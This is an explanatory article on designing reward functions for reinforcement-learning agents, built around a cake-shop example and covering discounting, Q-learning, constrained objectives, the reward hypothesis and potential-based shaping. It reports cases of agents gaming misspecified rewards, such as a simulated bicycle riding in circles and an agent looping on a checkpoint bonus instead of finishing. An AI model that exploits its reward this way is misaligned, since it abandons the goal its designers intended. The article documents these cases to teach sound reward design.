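# Designing reward functions for reinforcement-learning agents, and training them on records and in simulators

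## The learning agent, its reward and the cost of trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes a situation and picks an action, and its surroundings, called the environment, return a new situation and a number, the reward. Over many rounds, the agent increasingly chooses actions that have brought in more reward. Researchers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and companies have applied the method to recommendations, prices and stock.

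A reinforcement-learning agent isn't told the right answer and only finds out how its own choice turned out. This is the main difference from the more familiar kind of machine learning, where a program studies examples that people have already labelled. The designer therefore has to tell the agent what to do through the reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward function defines what the agent should do, and the learning algorithm determines how. If the reward function defines the wrong behaviour, a good algorithm will still find a way to produce it.

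### A shop that orders cakes

A shop orders cakes every morning. Each cake costs 6 and sells for 10, and any cake left over at closing time is worth nothing. Each day 4, 6 or 8 customers come, with equal chance, and each wants one cake. The shop may order 4, 6 or 8 cakes.

| Order | Profit if 4 come | Profit if 6 come | Profit if 8 come | Expected profit | Expected loss against ordering 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
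| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 24 | 17.33 | 0 |
| 8 | −8 | 12 | 32 | 12 | 5.33 |

Ordering six is best, though only slightly better than ordering four. Anyone who knew the three demand levels and their probabilities could work this out by hand and would not need a learning agent, but the agent starts without that knowledge.

In the shop, an action is an order of 4, 6 or 8 cakes, and the reward, for now, is the day's profit. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation, such as "always order six" or "toss a coin between four and six". The state is the information about the situation on which the choice depends. In the standard theory, the state and the action together must contain everything that helps to predict the next state and the next reward. A problem in that form is called a Markov decision process. Real agents often see less than the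 full state. A shop cannot observe, for instance, how many people are planning a birthday.

In the table above, the state never changes. Leftovers are thrown away, so today's order has no effect on tomorrow. This is a one-step problem, and the best policy is to place the order with the highest expected profit.

It stops being one as soon as customers who find an empty shelf stop coming back. With an order of four, the shop turns away an average of two customers a day (none, two or four, depending on demand). With an order of six, the average is two-thirds of a customer, and with an order of eight it is zero. Today's order changes tomorrow's demand, so the state has to include how many customers the shop still has, and the order that earns the most today may not earn the most over a year. Even a year's profit may not cover everything the owner cares about.

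### Adding up the future

To compare policies in the sequential shop, the agent needs one number for a whole stream of daily rewards. That number is the return, usually a discounted sum:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action taken at time $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a profit of 10 counts as 10 if it comes today, 9 if it comes tomorrow and 8.1 the day after. If the one-step shop orders six every day forever, its expected return is 17.33 / (1 − 0.9), or about 173. Only today's profit counts when $\gamma = 0$, but distant days count almost as much as today as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

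The discount factor changes what the agent learns, though practitioners often treat it as a technicality. Economists read it as a fact about a person's patience, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, whereas in reinforcement learning users often tune it, partly to keep an endless sum of rewards finite. At 0.9 per day, a profit 30 days away counts for about 4% of its face value, compared with 74% at 0.99. An agent using 0.9 would therefore give very little weight to losing a customer for good.

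### Action values and one update

Many learning algorithms estimate action values. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. If the action values are correct, the best policy is to take the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

Action values can rank actions differently from immediate rewards. Rawat solves a small example in which a bus engine has either low or high mileage. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1 per period, with an even chance that the engine moves to high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns only 0.2, and the engine stays at high mileage. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and restores low mileage. At high mileage, keeping the engine therefore earns 0.7 more in immediate reward than replacing it. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the action value is 4.31 for replacing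 and 4.08 for keeping, so the manager should replace the engine.

Rawat's case gives all the probabilities, so exact calculation is possible. Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest algorithms in the field, estimates action values from experience alone. After each action the agent corrects one entry in its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

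The state $s'$ is where the agent has landed, and the term with "max" is the highest value the table holds for that state. The part in brackets is the gap between the value estimated from the latest experience and the value currently in the table. The learning rate $\alpha$ (alpha) sets how much of that gap the agent closes.

In the sequential shop, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, suppose the table holds 170 for ordering six cakes when custom is full. The agent orders six, eight people come, and the profit is 24, the most that six cakes can earn. But two people leave with nothing and don't return. The next morning custom is thin, and the highest entry for thin custom is, say, 150. The estimate from this experience is therefore 24 + 0.9 × 150 = 159. This is 11 below the current entry, so the agent lowers the entry by a tenth of the difference, to 168.9.

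So the estimate fell even though the day's takings were the highest possible. If those two customers had come back, and 170 had been the highest entry for full custom, the estimate from the same day would have been 24 + 0.9 × 170 = 177, and the entry would have risen to 170.7. The order was penalized without any programmed rule about disappointed customers, because the state that followed it had a lower value. Repeated updates carry such effects back over many steps.

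A table of action values works for a shop with a few states and three orders, but not for a robot with a camera, which may never see exactly the same picture twice. For the robot, a neural network estimates the action values, an approach called deep reinforcement learning. The network introduces new difficulties, but the roles of reward, return and policy do not change.

### Why the agent must explore

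Suppose the agent begins in the one-step shop with zeros in its table, happens to order four on the first day, and earns 16. With a learning rate of 0.1, its entry for four becomes 1.6, while the entries for six and eight stay at zero. Four never earns less than 16, so if the agent always picks the highest entry, it will order four every day and never discover that six is better.

To avoid settling forever on its first decent result, an agent has to explore, which means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. Q-learning is guaranteed to reach the correct values only if the agent keeps sampling every action in every state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes several exploration schemes. The simplest is crude but effective at keeping the agent from getting stuck. The agent takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with some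 small probability $\varepsilon$ (epsilon). The other schemes are more refined.

Ordering four instead of six costs the shop 1.33 a day in expected profit, and ordering eight costs it 5.33. An agent that already knew the best order but still picked at random one day in ten would lose about 0.22 a day, or 81 a year, which seems tolerable.

Finding the best order is more expensive, because one day's profit is a very noisy guide. An order of eight earns anything from −8 to 32. The shop needs about 50 days of each order before the expected gap between six and eight is twice its standard error, a common rough test that a difference is more than luck. Ordering eight for 50 days loses about 267 compared with ordering six, which is more than 15 days of profit at the best order. The average profits for six and four are closer, so they are harder to tell apart. Four always earns 16, but the shop needs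 around 200 days of ordering six to estimate its average closely enough. If it also ordered four for 200 days, it would lose another 267.

These figures make live learning look worse than it has to be, because a sensible shopkeeper who ordered eight would see the whole day's demand and could work out what four or six would have earned. Plain Q-learning doesn't do this. But the figures also make live learning look better than it is, because they assume the one-step shop. Once disappointed customers stay away, each day of trying out four also drives off two people on average, and the shop keeps losing their business after the experiment has ended.

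### When the actions are real

A bad trial in the shop wastes some cake. In other settings a trial can break equipment or hurt someone, and far more trials are needed. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms need millions of interactions to produce a usable policy, according to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), a review of the robotics literature. On a physical robot those interactions take time and wear out the hardware, and careless exploration can cause collisions or falls. Outside robotics, Bista notes that a medical system cannot try dangerous treatments at random, and a network controller cannot overload a working network to see what happens.

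Trial and error can be too slow even when mistakes do no damage. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) observe that the interval between decisions can be hours in industrial plants and months in healthcare or advertising. There is also often only one copy of the system, which rules out the usual practice of running hundreds in parallel. In their own experiments, on simulated tasks such as making a humanoid figure walk, they ran each algorithm for 30,000 episodes, or complete attempts at the task. A shop that completed one episode a day would need 82 years to do the same. Ordering cakes is a much easier problem than walking, so this is not a forecast for the shop, but it shows how much more experience an agent can get in a laboratory simulation than in a business that opens once a day.

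An agent can also perform badly while learning and still end up with a good policy. Rawat illustrates this with a standard exercise in which an agent must cross a grid with a cliff along one edge. The shortest route runs beside the cliff. Q-learning finds that route, which is the best one for an agent that never takes a random step. But during training the agent does take random steps, and it sometimes falls off. Judged only by its final policy, the algorithm looks excellent, because that measure leaves out the falls. In a simulated grid, a fall only subtracts a few points from the agent's reward, but the operator of a real machine would have to pay for the damage.

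Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that exploratory actions on real systems are "rarely without consequence". But an operator who restricts exploration to limit the damage collects data from only a narrow range of situations and actions, which gives the agent less to learn from.

### Records and simulators

Existing records and simulators can replace most of the trial and error an agent would otherwise do in the real world. A business or hospital already has records of situations, what people did in them, and what happened next. Levine and colleagues define offline reinforcement learning as learning from a fixed set of such records, produced by someone else's decisions, with no new actions until training is over. The records describe real events, and learning from them adds no new real-world mistakes during training, but they cover only what people tried. If the cake shop has ordered six cakes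 every day for ten years, it has no record of a day with eight on the shelf. A simulator is a program that returns the next situation and reward for any action the agent tries. In a simulated shop, the agent can order eight cakes a million times and use up only computing time. However, what it learns there is only as good as the program's imitation of the customers, and *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that good simulators of real systems are rare and can be extremely difficult to build.

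Practitioners often combine training on records with training in simulators. In Rawat's account, a typical project trains first on historical records, refines the policy in a simulator, and then runs it live with learning switched off. Engineers on a pricing project at Tmall, the Chinese online marketplace, could not follow that order because they had no accurate simulator of its shoppers. They trained the policy on the logged decisions of pricing specialists, checked it against transactions they had held back, and then tested it on live traffic in field experiments of 15 to 30 days.

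## Deciding what outcomes to reward

So far the cake shop's agent has received the day's profit as its reward, mainly because profit is easy to write down. The owner may also want fewer customers to leave with nothing and fewer cakes to end up in the bin. Before training starts, someone has to decide which of these outcomes count, and how much. The field has paid this decision little attention. Rawat observes that engineers typically take the objective as given and focus on computing a good policy for it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found that the standard textbook has only four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no performance measure already exists. Their article examines this problem for self-driving cars, and much of it also applies to a shop.

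### Listing the outcomes and the people they affect

A designer can begin by writing down every outcome that matters and who it matters to. For a car, Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the vehicle. The people concerned include passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents. Their interests may deserve different weights in different regions, so the same car could need more than one reward function.

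The agent will be indifferent to any outcome the designer leaves off the list. A car that earns reward only for progress may accelerate and brake hard enough to make its passengers ill. The shop's list includes only profit, customers turned away, and cakes thrown away.

Each item in the reward function should be a result that somebody wants, not a way of getting it. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". They judged that 13 of the 19 published driving projects they reviewed had broken this rule, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalizing it for changing lanes. Such habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Designers often add hints like these to speed up learning, and there are safe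 ways to do so, provided the hints stay separate from the statement of the goal.

Even a genuine outcome can be hard to measure. Knox and colleagues tried scoring progress as the fraction of the route covered. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway then gets the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though Knox and colleagues much prefer the second.

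### One unit, and a weight for each outcome

The outcomes on the list come in different units. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, a day in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious rate for converting one into another. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, based on what people would pay for each outcome. Governments already do this, even for deaths. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so cutting the risk of a death on one trip by one in a million is worth $11.60. But willingness to pay depends on income, so someone still has to decide whose valuations to use.

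Driving researchers have mostly set the weights in their reward functions by trial and error. All eight teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive and adjusted the reward until they liked the result. Weights chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training that the team used. Changing the reward is reasonable when the agent's behaviour has taught the designer something about what they want, but much less reasonable when the reason is that the algorithm is struggling.

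The shop's owner can set a weight by estimating a cost. Suppose each customer who leaves empty-handed costs the shop 10 in future custom.

| Order | Expected profit today | Average customers turned away | Average cakes left over | Profit minus 10 per customer turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 6 | 17.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 10.67 |
| 8 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 12 |

An agent that maximizes today's profit will order six. One that minimizes waste will order four, by far the worst choice for the owner. Eight scores highest on the full objective, in the last column. This is the owner's task metric, the measure of what they want and how they would judge a finished policy. Today's profit is only a proxy reward, which stands in for the task metric and partly agrees with it. Both rank six above four, but only the task metric ranks eight highest.

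The owner doesn't need to know that the cost is exactly 10. If the charge per lost customer is $c$, ordering six is worth $17.33 - 0.67c$ and ordering eight is worth 12, so the best order changes from six to eight when $c$ passes 8. Each cake sold brings in a margin of 4, so the owner only has to judge whether a disappointed customer would otherwise have bought more than two further cakes. If the answer is about two, both orders are worth nearly the same and it hardly matters which one the agent learns.

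It's easy to count one outcome twice. Profit already subtracts the 6 paid for every cake thrown away. If an owner who dislikes waste subtracts another 6 per leftover cake, the three orders would be valued at −4, 6.67 and 0, and the agent would go back to ordering six. An owner who minds waste for its own sake could subtract something extra, but should do so deliberately. The car has the same problem if its reward contains both a collision penalty and a charge for repairs, since a dented bumper would trigger both.

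The penalty of 10 for lost future business can also cause double counting, so it belongs only in the one-step shop. In the sequential shop, the return already includes that loss.

### Recording the outcomes and weighting them later

A company that stores only a finished reward in its records has to rebuild them whenever it changes its mind about the weights. Engineers at Facebook avoided this in Horizon, their platform for applying reinforcement learning to the company's own products. As Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe it, each record holds a set of separate metrics, and the user supplies the weights when training begins. The software then computes the reward as

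$$R = w \cdot M = \sum_i w_i M_i$$

where $M_i$ is the value of metric $i$ in that record and $w_i$ is its weight. (Facebook later renamed the platform ReAgent.)

In the shop, $M$ could list profit, customers turned away and cakes left over. On a day with six cakes and eight customers, $M = (24, 2, 0)$. With weights of $(1, 0, 0)$ the reward is 24, and with $(1, -10, 0)$ it is 4. The owner can use the same records to train a separate policy for each set of weights.

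Facebook used such a reward to decide which notifications to send to people's phones. The agent gained reward when people interacted or were active on the site, and lost some for every notification it sent, which kept the volume down. Horizon could also estimate how a new policy would do on each metric separately, which is useful because the total reward can rise while a metric the company cares about gets worse.

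The reward weights can only apply to outcomes that were recorded. A till records only sales, so a day when six customers bought six cakes looks the same as a day when two more people came in and left without buying anything. If the owner might ever care about those people, the staff should start counting them now, even if their weight is zero for now.

Some methods put off the choice of weights until after training. Knox and colleagues describe multi-objective algorithms that evaluate a set of policies, so that the operator can pick the best one once the weights are known. This would suit a car whose fuel price changes every week, though someone must still choose the weights before the car drives.

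### A price or a limit

A weight works as a price. At 10 per lost customer, the agent will turn someone away whenever doing so saves the shop more than 10. Some outcomes shouldn't be for sale in this way. If a rule must hold every single time, the simplest method is to take the forbidden actions off the agent's menu. Other limits apply to a total or an average, such as a monthly emissions quota, and for these researchers use a constrained Markov decision process. It has one main reward and one or more further rewards with a minimum level for each:

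$$\max_\pi V_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(\pi) \ge \theta_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, n$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $V_0(\pi)$ is its expected return under the main reward $r_0$, $V_i(\pi)$ is its expected return under the additional reward $r_i$, and $\theta_i$ is the minimum value allowed for $V_i(\pi)$. A quantity to be kept low, such as the number of customers turned away, is written as a negative reward.

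The usual way to solve such a problem brings prices back in. The Lagrangian form gives each limit a multiplier $\lambda_i$ (lambda), which charges the policy for falling short:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; V_0(\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i \left( V_i(\pi) - \theta_i \right)$$

With the multipliers fixed, this is an ordinary problem with the single reward $r_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i r_i$. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, explains why a limit is still not equivalent to a penalty with the right weight.

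Suppose the shop's owner wants the highest profit today but will accept turning away at most one customer every three days on average. Ordering six turns away two every three days, which is too many. Ordering eight turns away nobody and earns 12. Tossing a coin each morning to choose between six and eight turns away one customer every three days and earns 14.67, so it is the best policy.

No fixed penalty will reliably produce the even mixture. If the penalty is below 8 per customer, the agent always orders six and breaks the limit. If it is above 8, the agent always orders eight and gives up 2.67 a day. The correct multiplier is exactly 8, but at that penalty ordering six, ordering eight and every mixture of the two all score 12, so the agent has no reason to settle on the even mixture.

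Szepesvári recommends adjusting the multipliers while the policy is still learning. The algorithm raises a multiplier when the policy breaks the limit and lowers it when the policy is within the limit, while changing the policy in small steps. In his simulation, with one state and two actions, the policy settled at the right mixture of actions when the multiplier changed faster than the policy. When the speeds were reversed, as he says they are in nearly all papers that use two speeds, the policy kept swinging from one extreme to the other. Even the working version oscillated and converged slowly, which worried him because the problem was so simple.

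A shop that decides by coin toss may also have to explain this to its customers. Szepesvári notes that decisions made by chance raise questions of accountability, but that ruling them out can lead to much worse results in some problems. A shop could alternate between six and eight instead, but a self-driving car has no similarly easy alternative.

A limit on an average also allows bad days. Under the coin-toss policy, the shop still sends two people away on one day in six. Once the policy meets the limit, the agent gets no credit for doing better. A price therefore seems the better choice when the owner can say roughly what an outcome is worth. A limit seems better when a law or contract sets the figure, or when people can agree on a tolerable level but not on a price.

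### The discount factor, the end of an episode and the time step

The same outcomes and weights can produce different behaviour depending on the discount factor, the conditions that end an attempt, and the length of a time step. Papers often leave these settings out. Of ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully stated all three settings and its reward.

When a task has a natural end, as a drive does, Knox and colleagues judge the reward without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted future rewards to help the algorithm learn. The designer should say whether the discount factor is part of the goal or only an aid to training, because a shopkeeper who lowers it to make training more stable also changes the goal.

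Where an episode ends also affects which outcomes the agent takes into account. Suppose the sequential shop's agent trains on one-week episodes, with profit as the reward and nothing counted after Saturday's close. Losing customers on Saturday then doesn't reduce its return, so it will order six on Saturdays even if it orders eight on other days. To prevent this, the designer can include profit from after the weekend in the return, or add a final reward for the customers the shop still has.

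The right discount factor depends on the time step. Suppose the shop starts baking to order, and the agent now decides every hour, ten times a day instead of once. A discount factor of 0.9 per step, which used to shrink tomorrow's profit by a tenth, now shrinks it by about two-thirds, because $0.9^{10}$ is roughly 0.35. To keep the old preference, the designer needs a factor of about 0.9895 per hour. Any fixed charge per step must also be divided by ten, or the daily total will be ten times as large.

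### Can one number express every goal?

All of this assumes that a goal can be expressed as a single reward. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time.

Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues (2021) went further in *Reward is enough*, hypothesizing that maximizing reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language, social intelligence and imitation, without defining a specialized problem for each. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied directly in *Scalar reward is not enough*, disputing that a single number suffices. The bolder hypothesis matters little to someone designing a reward, who needs to know whether the owner's goal can be written as a reward at all. An agent could become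 extremely clever by maximizing the shop's profit and still order six when the owner wants eight.

Some goals can't be expressed as a reward function, at least not as a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step and not on the whole history. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) for several kinds of goals, including sets of acceptable policies. One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the agent knows only its position, no Markov reward ranks the four acceptable policies above all others.

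In the shop, their simplest case would be an owner who wants the weekday and Saturday orders to differ, one being six and the other eight, and doesn't mind which is which. For both arrangements to earn the most reward, six and eight must be equally good on weekdays and equally good on Saturdays. But then ordering six every day, which the owner doesn't want, earns just as much.

Abel and colleagues tested how often a reward can express a goal by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets a reward could express. Random sets may not resemble the goals that people have, so the exact fractions that a reward could express are of little use to a designer.

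Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked instead what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between possible histories, and between gambles over histories. Four of their five conditions are the standard axioms of rational choice from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: the owner can compare any two prospects, even if only to be indifferent between them.
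- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if one prospect lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble on the better and the worse is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: if the owner prefers A to B, they still do when the same chance of some third prospect C is mixed into both.

These four guarantee a consistent score for whole histories, but the reward for one day might still depend on everything that happened before it. The fifth condition removes that dependence. If the same event $t$ happens before either of two histories, it may shrink the gap in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, but it may not otherwise alter how they compare. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference meets all five conditions exactly when its score $u$ has the form

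$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the event $t$ followed by the history $h$. This is a Markov reward plus a discounted future, with a discount that may vary from step to step.

An owner who can tolerate one bad day but not two in a row breaks the fifth condition. The owner finds a good day and a bad day equally acceptable on their own, but not after a bad day. Adding yesterday's result to the state fixes this, because the reward can then depend on it. The same fix works for the agent on the grid if the state includes its first direction.

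Adding information to the state also lets rewards express some goals about risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second number, again 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if the state includes the first number. Many apparent failures of the reward hypothesis therefore occur because the state leaves out information the agent needs.

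The owner with a limit on lost customers is harder to accommodate, because that goal breaks independence. This owner prefers ordering eight every day to ordering six every day, since ordering six loses more customers than the limit allows. Now mix each option with an even chance of ordering eight. The first mixture is still eight every day, earning 12. The second is the coin toss between six and eight, which meets the limit and earns 14.67, so the owner now prefers the option that includes six. Extra memory doesn't remove this reversal, because the owner's preference depends on what else might have happened, not on what did. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show similarly that no fixed Markov reward can express, as a whole, the wider class of goals that depend on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. This class includes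 constrained problems.

If the owner invented the limit as a rough guide, one could fairly reply that a preference that reverses like this is irrational, and that the owner should decide how much exceeding the limit is worth. That reply is weak when the limit comes from a regulator, who doesn't care what exceeding it is worth to the owner.

If the environment is small and fully known, a designer can check whether a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, and searches for a reward that ranks the acceptable policies highest. It returns such a reward or reports that none exists. They tested it on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a slippery floor that sometimes made the agent slide sideways. The acceptable policies kept well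 clear of the fire. With the computed reward, Q-learning quickly found an acceptable policy. With the obvious reward, plus one for the goal and minus one for the fire, it learned a slightly different policy, because that reward made somewhat different policies optimal.

The check depends on knowing the environment exactly. Abel and colleagues also prove that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. So if a designer isn't sure how a shop's customers behave, a reward that expresses the goal under the designer's assumptions may not express it in the actual shop.

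## Adding hints without changing the goal

A reward can express the owner's goal exactly and still be very hard to learn from. This happens most often when the agent gets a reward only on success, such as 10 for reaching the end of an obstacle course and nothing before that. Researchers call such a reward sparse. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps, as the cake shop's daily profit does. That profit would become a sparse reward if the owner gave the agent only a single figure at the end of each year.

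### Why rare rewards teach slowly

Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the agent makes ten correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and any mistake ends the attempt. An agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. With twenty choices, it will succeed about once in a million. Until the first success, a Q-learning agent that started with zeros in its table learns nothing, because every reward and table entry is zero, so every correction is too. The first success changes only the entry for the last choice. The value then spreads back one choice at a time over later attempts.

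The Danish physicist Jette Randløv trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle, and its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. Randløv's 1998 magazine article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") reports that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance. If the agent turns the handlebars one way, then the other, then back, and then falls, it's hard to tell which turn was to blame.

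A large advantage of sparse rewards is that the designer needn't know how to do the task. Randløv's example is a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro, which learned by playing more than a million games against itself. It came to play one opening differently from the experts, and later analysis showed that its way was better. Rewarding it for copying expert openings would have discouraged that discovery.

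### When the bonus is worth more than the finish

Few designers want to wait for a million games, so they add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards meant to speed up learning. Suppose the obstacle course has a checkpoint on the way to the finish, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each arrival there. The agent can step off the checkpoint and back on again, arriving every second step. With a discount factor of 0.99, doing this for ever is worth

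$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50$$

The finish is worth only 10, so the best policy under the new reward is never to finish.

A smaller bonus fixes this example, but the fix depends on the discount factor. At 0.1 per arrival, the loop is worth about 5, and the agent does better by finishing. If someone later raises the discount factor to 0.999, the loop is worth about 50 again.

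The designer could also give the bonus only once per attempt. This removes the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. If the checkpoint lies off the shortest route and the finish is close, a bonus of 1 is worth a detour of about ten steps, because that delay reduces the value of finishing by about a tenth.

The best-known real case also involves a bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave an agent the harder task of balancing and riding to a goal at the same time. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), quotes their account of the first experiments. The reward function rewarded progress towards the goal but had no matching penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles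 with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because on each lap it gained reward while approaching the goal and lost none while moving away.

Knox and colleagues, who found shaping in most of the driving papers they reviewed, warn that the extra reward can make the agent learn faster while lowering the best performance it can reach. This failure is harder to spot than a bicycle going in circles, because a designer who looks only at the speed of learning will think the hint has worked.

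### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ (phi), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

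$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount factor the agent uses for its return. The agent gains by moving to a more promising state but has to pay when it leaves.

If the checkpoint has a potential of 1 and the place next to it has a potential of 0, stepping onto the checkpoint earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Stepping off earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, but this comes one step later, so it counts as −0.99. The loop therefore earns zero, however often the agent repeats it.

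The same cancellation works on any path. Suppose the agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. Its shaping rewards add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so only the two ends remain. If the attempt finishes at $s_T$, the designer sets the potential there to zero. If it goes on for ever, $\gamma^T$ shrinks the last term to nothing, provided the potentials stay within fixed bounds. Either way,

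$$\text{shaped return} = \text{original return} - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's actions don't affect its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount of reward, and the ranking of policies and the gaps between them stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

This gives the cake shop's owner a safe way to warn the agent about losing customers. In the sequential shop, a plain penalty of 10 per lost customer would count the loss twice, but a potential avoids that. Suppose the potential is 0 when custom is full and −20 when two customers have gone. On a day when the shop sells six cakes and two disappointed customers leave for good, the shaping reward with a discount factor of 0.9 is 0.9 × (−20) − 0 = −18, so the agent receives 6 instead of 24. On every later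 day with thin custom, it receives an extra 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. Discounted back to the day of the loss, these extra rewards add up to 18, which cancels the penalty. The agent gets the warning on the day of the mistake, long before it could have learned from profits alone how much thin custom reduces them.

### A hint is only a first guess

The choice of potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it does affect how quickly the agent finds that policy. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, which is the highest of its correct action values. The shaped value of every state would then be zero, as Klassen notes, and learning would be easy because the agent would only have to look one step ahead. A designer who already knew those values would have little need to train an agent, so in practice designers guess. Ng and colleagues tried a grid where moves succeeded 80%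 of the time, and set the potential to minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag it collected.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learning agent with the shaping reward makes the same corrections as an agent without it whose table entries start out higher by the potential of each state. The two agents also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as the choice depends only on differences between entries, as it does in nearly all the usual exploration schemes. In the shop, the warning about lost customers has the same effect as subtracting 20 from the starting value of every entry for states with few customers.

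So a bad potential is a bad starting guess, and the agent may need a long time to correct it. Wiewiora notes that if the entries start below their true values, the time to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which takes its potentials from a language model, also acknowledges that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

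Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested how much the choice of potential matters. Their agent had to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with one gap, and could see only the squares near it. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path around the lava. Both had the form that Ng and colleagues proved safe. The agent learned faster with the shortest-path potential than with no hint, but the straight-line potential made no detectable difference. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained 20 agents with a bonus for getting closer and no penalty for moving away, the same mistake as in the bicycle experiment, and none of them learned the task.

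The straight-line potential also more than doubled deaths in lava early in training, probably because the potential must be zero wherever an attempt ends. Without that rule, the guarantee fails because the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ stays in the return. If the obstacle course had a pit with a potential of 20, an agent could gain almost 20 by falling straight in, about twice what it gets for finishing.

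Setting the potential to zero at every ending removes that incentive, but individual rewards can still mislead the agent. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potentials were negative distances, running from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. When an agent halfway across stepped into lava, its potential jumped from −0.5 to 0, so it received about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned only about 0.12. Over a whole attempt, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or finishes, so dying is never the best policy. But before the agent has learned this, the immediate reward can lead it to die more often. Those extra deaths do no harm in a simulator, but on a real machine they could make the hint unusable.

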